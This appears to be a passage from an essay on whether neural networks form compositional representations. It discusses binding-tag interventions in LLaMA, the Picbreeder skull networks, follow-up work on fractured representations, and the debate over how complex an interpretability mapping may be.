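The images in these experiments had no order or roles to keep track of. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied a simple case of binding in Meta's LLaMA models. The model read that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then had to name the city where one of them lives. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, it has to bind Thailand to Bob, which means recording that the two go together.

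They proposed that the model adds a tag to each item, with the same tag for items that belong together. If $f(a)$ represents the country $a$ and $b(k)$ is the tag for the pair in position $k$, then the activation vector for the country is

$$\Gamma(a,k) = f(a) + b(k).$$

This scheme avoids the problem with plain sums because the model keeps a separate activation vector for each word instead of adding everything together. France's vector includes the first tag, Thailand's includes the second, and the names' vectors include matching tags of their own.

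To test the proposal, Feng and Steinhardt averaged over 500 examples to estimate the difference between the two tags for countries. They added this difference to France's vector and subtracted it from Thailand's, which should make the model treat Thailand as Alice's country. They did the same with the names, using a difference estimated from names, and then swapped both pairs of tags at once. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that matched the original text:

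| Change | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Swap both, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

The double swap is the most informative result. The second swap undid the first, as we would expect if the model matches countries to names by their tags. If the swaps had merely disrupted the model, two should have caused more damage than one.

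The tags also worked outside the task they came from. In a version with three people, the researchers erased the tags and replaced them with tags from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags and 31% with random vectors. Tags from a task about fruits gave 80%, tags from one about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies gave only 47%.

Both parts of the sum are therefore reusable. The same representation of France works with either tag, and a tag can be reused with any country and even in other tasks. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that compositional thought needs parts like these, and an intervention shows that the model uses them.

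The experiment covered a narrow range of combinations, though, because, as Vegner and colleagues point out, it used relations that can't be reversed. Alice can live in France, but France can't live in Alice. In "John loves Mary", a tag that only marked John and Mary as belonging together would be the same for both people, so the model would need something else to record who loves whom.

Models also bind in other ways. Feng and Steinhardt found the tags in every sufficiently large model they tested, but on one question-answering task the model used another method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and concluded that they combine three mechanisms. The first finds an item by its position among the pairs, which works well at the beginning and end of a long list but poorly in the middle. The second uses the item's partner, and the third uses a pointer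 to the item itself. Someone who removed only one of these mechanisms might see little change in the answers and wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using it.

### Circuits for variables and rules

Binding matters in programming too. If a program sets *x* to 5 and then sets *y* to *x*, finding the value of *y* requires keeping track of what each letter stands for. According to Millière and Buckner, Y. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that transformers can learn to do this systematically from artificial data. The transformers developed specialised circuits that use the vector space as a memory with addresses, storing a value in one place and looking it up later.

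Tang and colleagues (2025; also described by Millière and Buckner) worked out the steps a transformer uses to handle new combinations in one artificial task, and traced them to particular attention heads, the components that move information between words. Some heads pass on each item's position in the sequence, and others fetch the items that a function should act on.

Such circuits come much closer than a list of features to explaining how a network combines parts. They are also evidence against the claim that a transformer can't learn such a procedure without built-in symbols. But these networks were trained on artificial data designed around the task, so models trained on ordinary text may not have similar circuits. Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether such mechanisms amount to a classical symbol system.

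### Networks with the same output and different insides

A network can also behave perfectly without organising its parts in this way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw virtually the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a point in the picture and gives its colour. The picture shows everything the network can do, and researchers can display the activity of each unit as a picture too.

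One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of 15. The site randomly altered the networks behind the chosen pictures to produce the next set. The other network had the same architecture but started with random weights and learned to copy the finished skull picture through conventional training.

In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, no layer before the last represents the two sides as symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network handles the same thing, such as the shape of an eye socket, by separate means in different places, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect each other.

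They then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained copy, every change distorted the picture in a meaningless way. They chose the examples to show each network at its best, but published the full set.

The trained copy might have the same neat parts along directions that don't match its individual units, so Kumar and colleagues also looked along the main directions of variation in each layer and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained copy still looked disorganised, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways. This makes that possibility less plausible, though it doesn't rule out every other way of dividing up the activations.

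It is harder to say what the skull implies about language models. The network was trained only to copy one picture, so nothing in its training rewarded it for reusing the left side to draw the right. A language model must handle many sentences about bridges, so its training rewards reuse more. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to do the most harm where training examples are sparse.

Their evidence from a language model is a counting problem given to GPT-3, a 2020 model. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave 10 as the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects. But it might have used one procedure that the animal words disrupted, and the six answers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but as the skull shows, that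 doesn't prove that they are better organised internally.

Vegner and colleagues describe a stronger example, from Vafa and colleagues (2024). A transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan was excellent at predicting the next turn, but its implicit map of the city included streets that don't exist. When the researchers forced the transformer to take detours, it found far fewer valid routes.

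### Whether ordinary training has to produce fracture

Kumar and colleagues did not claim that ordinary training always produces fractured representations, and follow-up studies have looked for ways to avoid them. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that whether a network avoids them depends on how many layers it has and which connections it keeps. They repeatedly removed units that closely duplicated others in the same layer and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units were more symmetrical and easier to interpret.

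They measured organisation by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero. The measure has a weakness, because a weight that does almost nothing would also pass, but the comparison suggests that the number of connections matters less than which ones remain.

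In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network alongside a second one that learned to compress and rebuild the first network's activations. They penalised the first network when this was difficult. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favoured them. A network trained with the penalty to draw a butterfly had more regular internal patterns than one trained without it.

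They also tried the method on division modulo 97, where networks memorise first and generalise much later, as they do with the addition modulo 113 described earlier. With the penalty, a transformer typically needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new examples. This is some evidence that regular representations help networks generalise, which the pictures alone could not show. But the penalty might have sped up learning in some other way.

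Breeding pictures may not be enough to produce neat parts either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. The network behind one resulting skull was much less fractured than the trained copy, but it had no parts as neat as a control for opening the mouth. These studies are all consistent with the claim that two networks can produce the same output from very different parts. They suggest that the difference depends on details of design and training, so researchers have to check each network.

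### When a mapping can match anything

To say that a network carries out a particular procedure, researchers need a mapping between its activations and the steps of that procedure. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such a mapping is worthless as evidence if there is no limit on how complicated it can be.

One example is the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple procedure would record whether the second sentence starts with the first or second name listed, then give the other name. To test whether a model uses this procedure, researchers look for a part of its activations that holds the record. They replace that part with the corresponding part from a text whose second sentence starts with the first name listed, and check whether the answer changes to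 "Kristi". The score is the share of replacements that produce the answer expected from the procedure.

Researchers usually don't know where the record is, so they train a mapping to find it. The mapping turns the activation vector into a new list of numbers. The researchers replace some of these numbers, then run the mapping in reverse to produce an altered activation vector. Most studies allow only linear mappings, which amount to choosing new directions in the activation space.

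Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, a perfect mapping exists between any network and any procedure for the same task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the procedure.
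- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation vector that is unique to one input identifies that input. A flexible enough mapping can therefore compute the procedure's answer for that input and select an activation vector that makes the later layers output it. The mapping itself carries out the procedure, much as the programmers of Block's conversation machine worked out its replies.

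Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Flexible mappings matched the procedure for "Juana" and "Kristi" perfectly, even in untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible mapping gave almost perfect scores from the beginning. The scores of linear mappings rose more closely in line with the model's performance.

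Sutter and colleagues discuss several ways to limit the mapping. The simplest is to allow only linear mappings, which makes sense if there is reason to think the model stores the relevant information along directions. But a linear mapping could miss information stored in other ways, such as the loop for the days of the week. Even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so some of the answer may have come from the mapping rather than the model.

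Researchers could also weigh a mapping's score against its complexity, as they do with probes, but nobody has established how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. A more promising limit is to require the mapping to work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, it failed. A mapping based on a general record of the order of names should have worked for any names.

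Feng and Steinhardt's binding tags hold up well against this objection. They found the tags by subtracting averages, which leaves little room for the method itself to create the result. Random vectors had no effect, and the tags carried over to other tasks. Passing such checks with a simple method is better evidence than getting a perfect score with a complicated one.

### An intervention that would count for or against compositional concepts

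Suppose a model reads "The boat is under the bridge" and correctly answers questions about it. A researcher uses a linear mapping, trained on a limited set of sentences, to look for the model's representation of the bridge. She then replaces that representation with the one for a tunnel, and separately swaps whatever records which object is underneath.

The result would support compositional concepts if both changes worked in sentences and tasks that were not used to make the mapping. After the first change, the model should draw conclusions about tunnels, describe a tunnel, and recognise a picture of the new scene if it can process pictures, while its output about the boat stays the same. After the second, it should put the bridge under the boat, although such sentences are rare in its training data. The changes should also work when made together. Neither random vectors of the same size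 nor the same method applied to an untrained network should produce these effects.

If the model needed a different change for each task or sentence, that would be evidence against compositional concepts. The table with four entries would need a different change for each, even though it answered every question correctly. If replacing the bridge also altered the boat, the two would not be independent parts.

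A change with no effect would be harder to interpret, because the model might have a second copy of the information, as Lovering and Pavlick's networks may have had. The researcher would first have to show that her method works on networks she had built to combine known parts, including one that stores each part twice. Suppose the method found and changed both copies there, but nothing it found in the language model could change the bridge in more than one kind of sentence. That would be good evidence that the model has no single concept of a bridge to combine with others.
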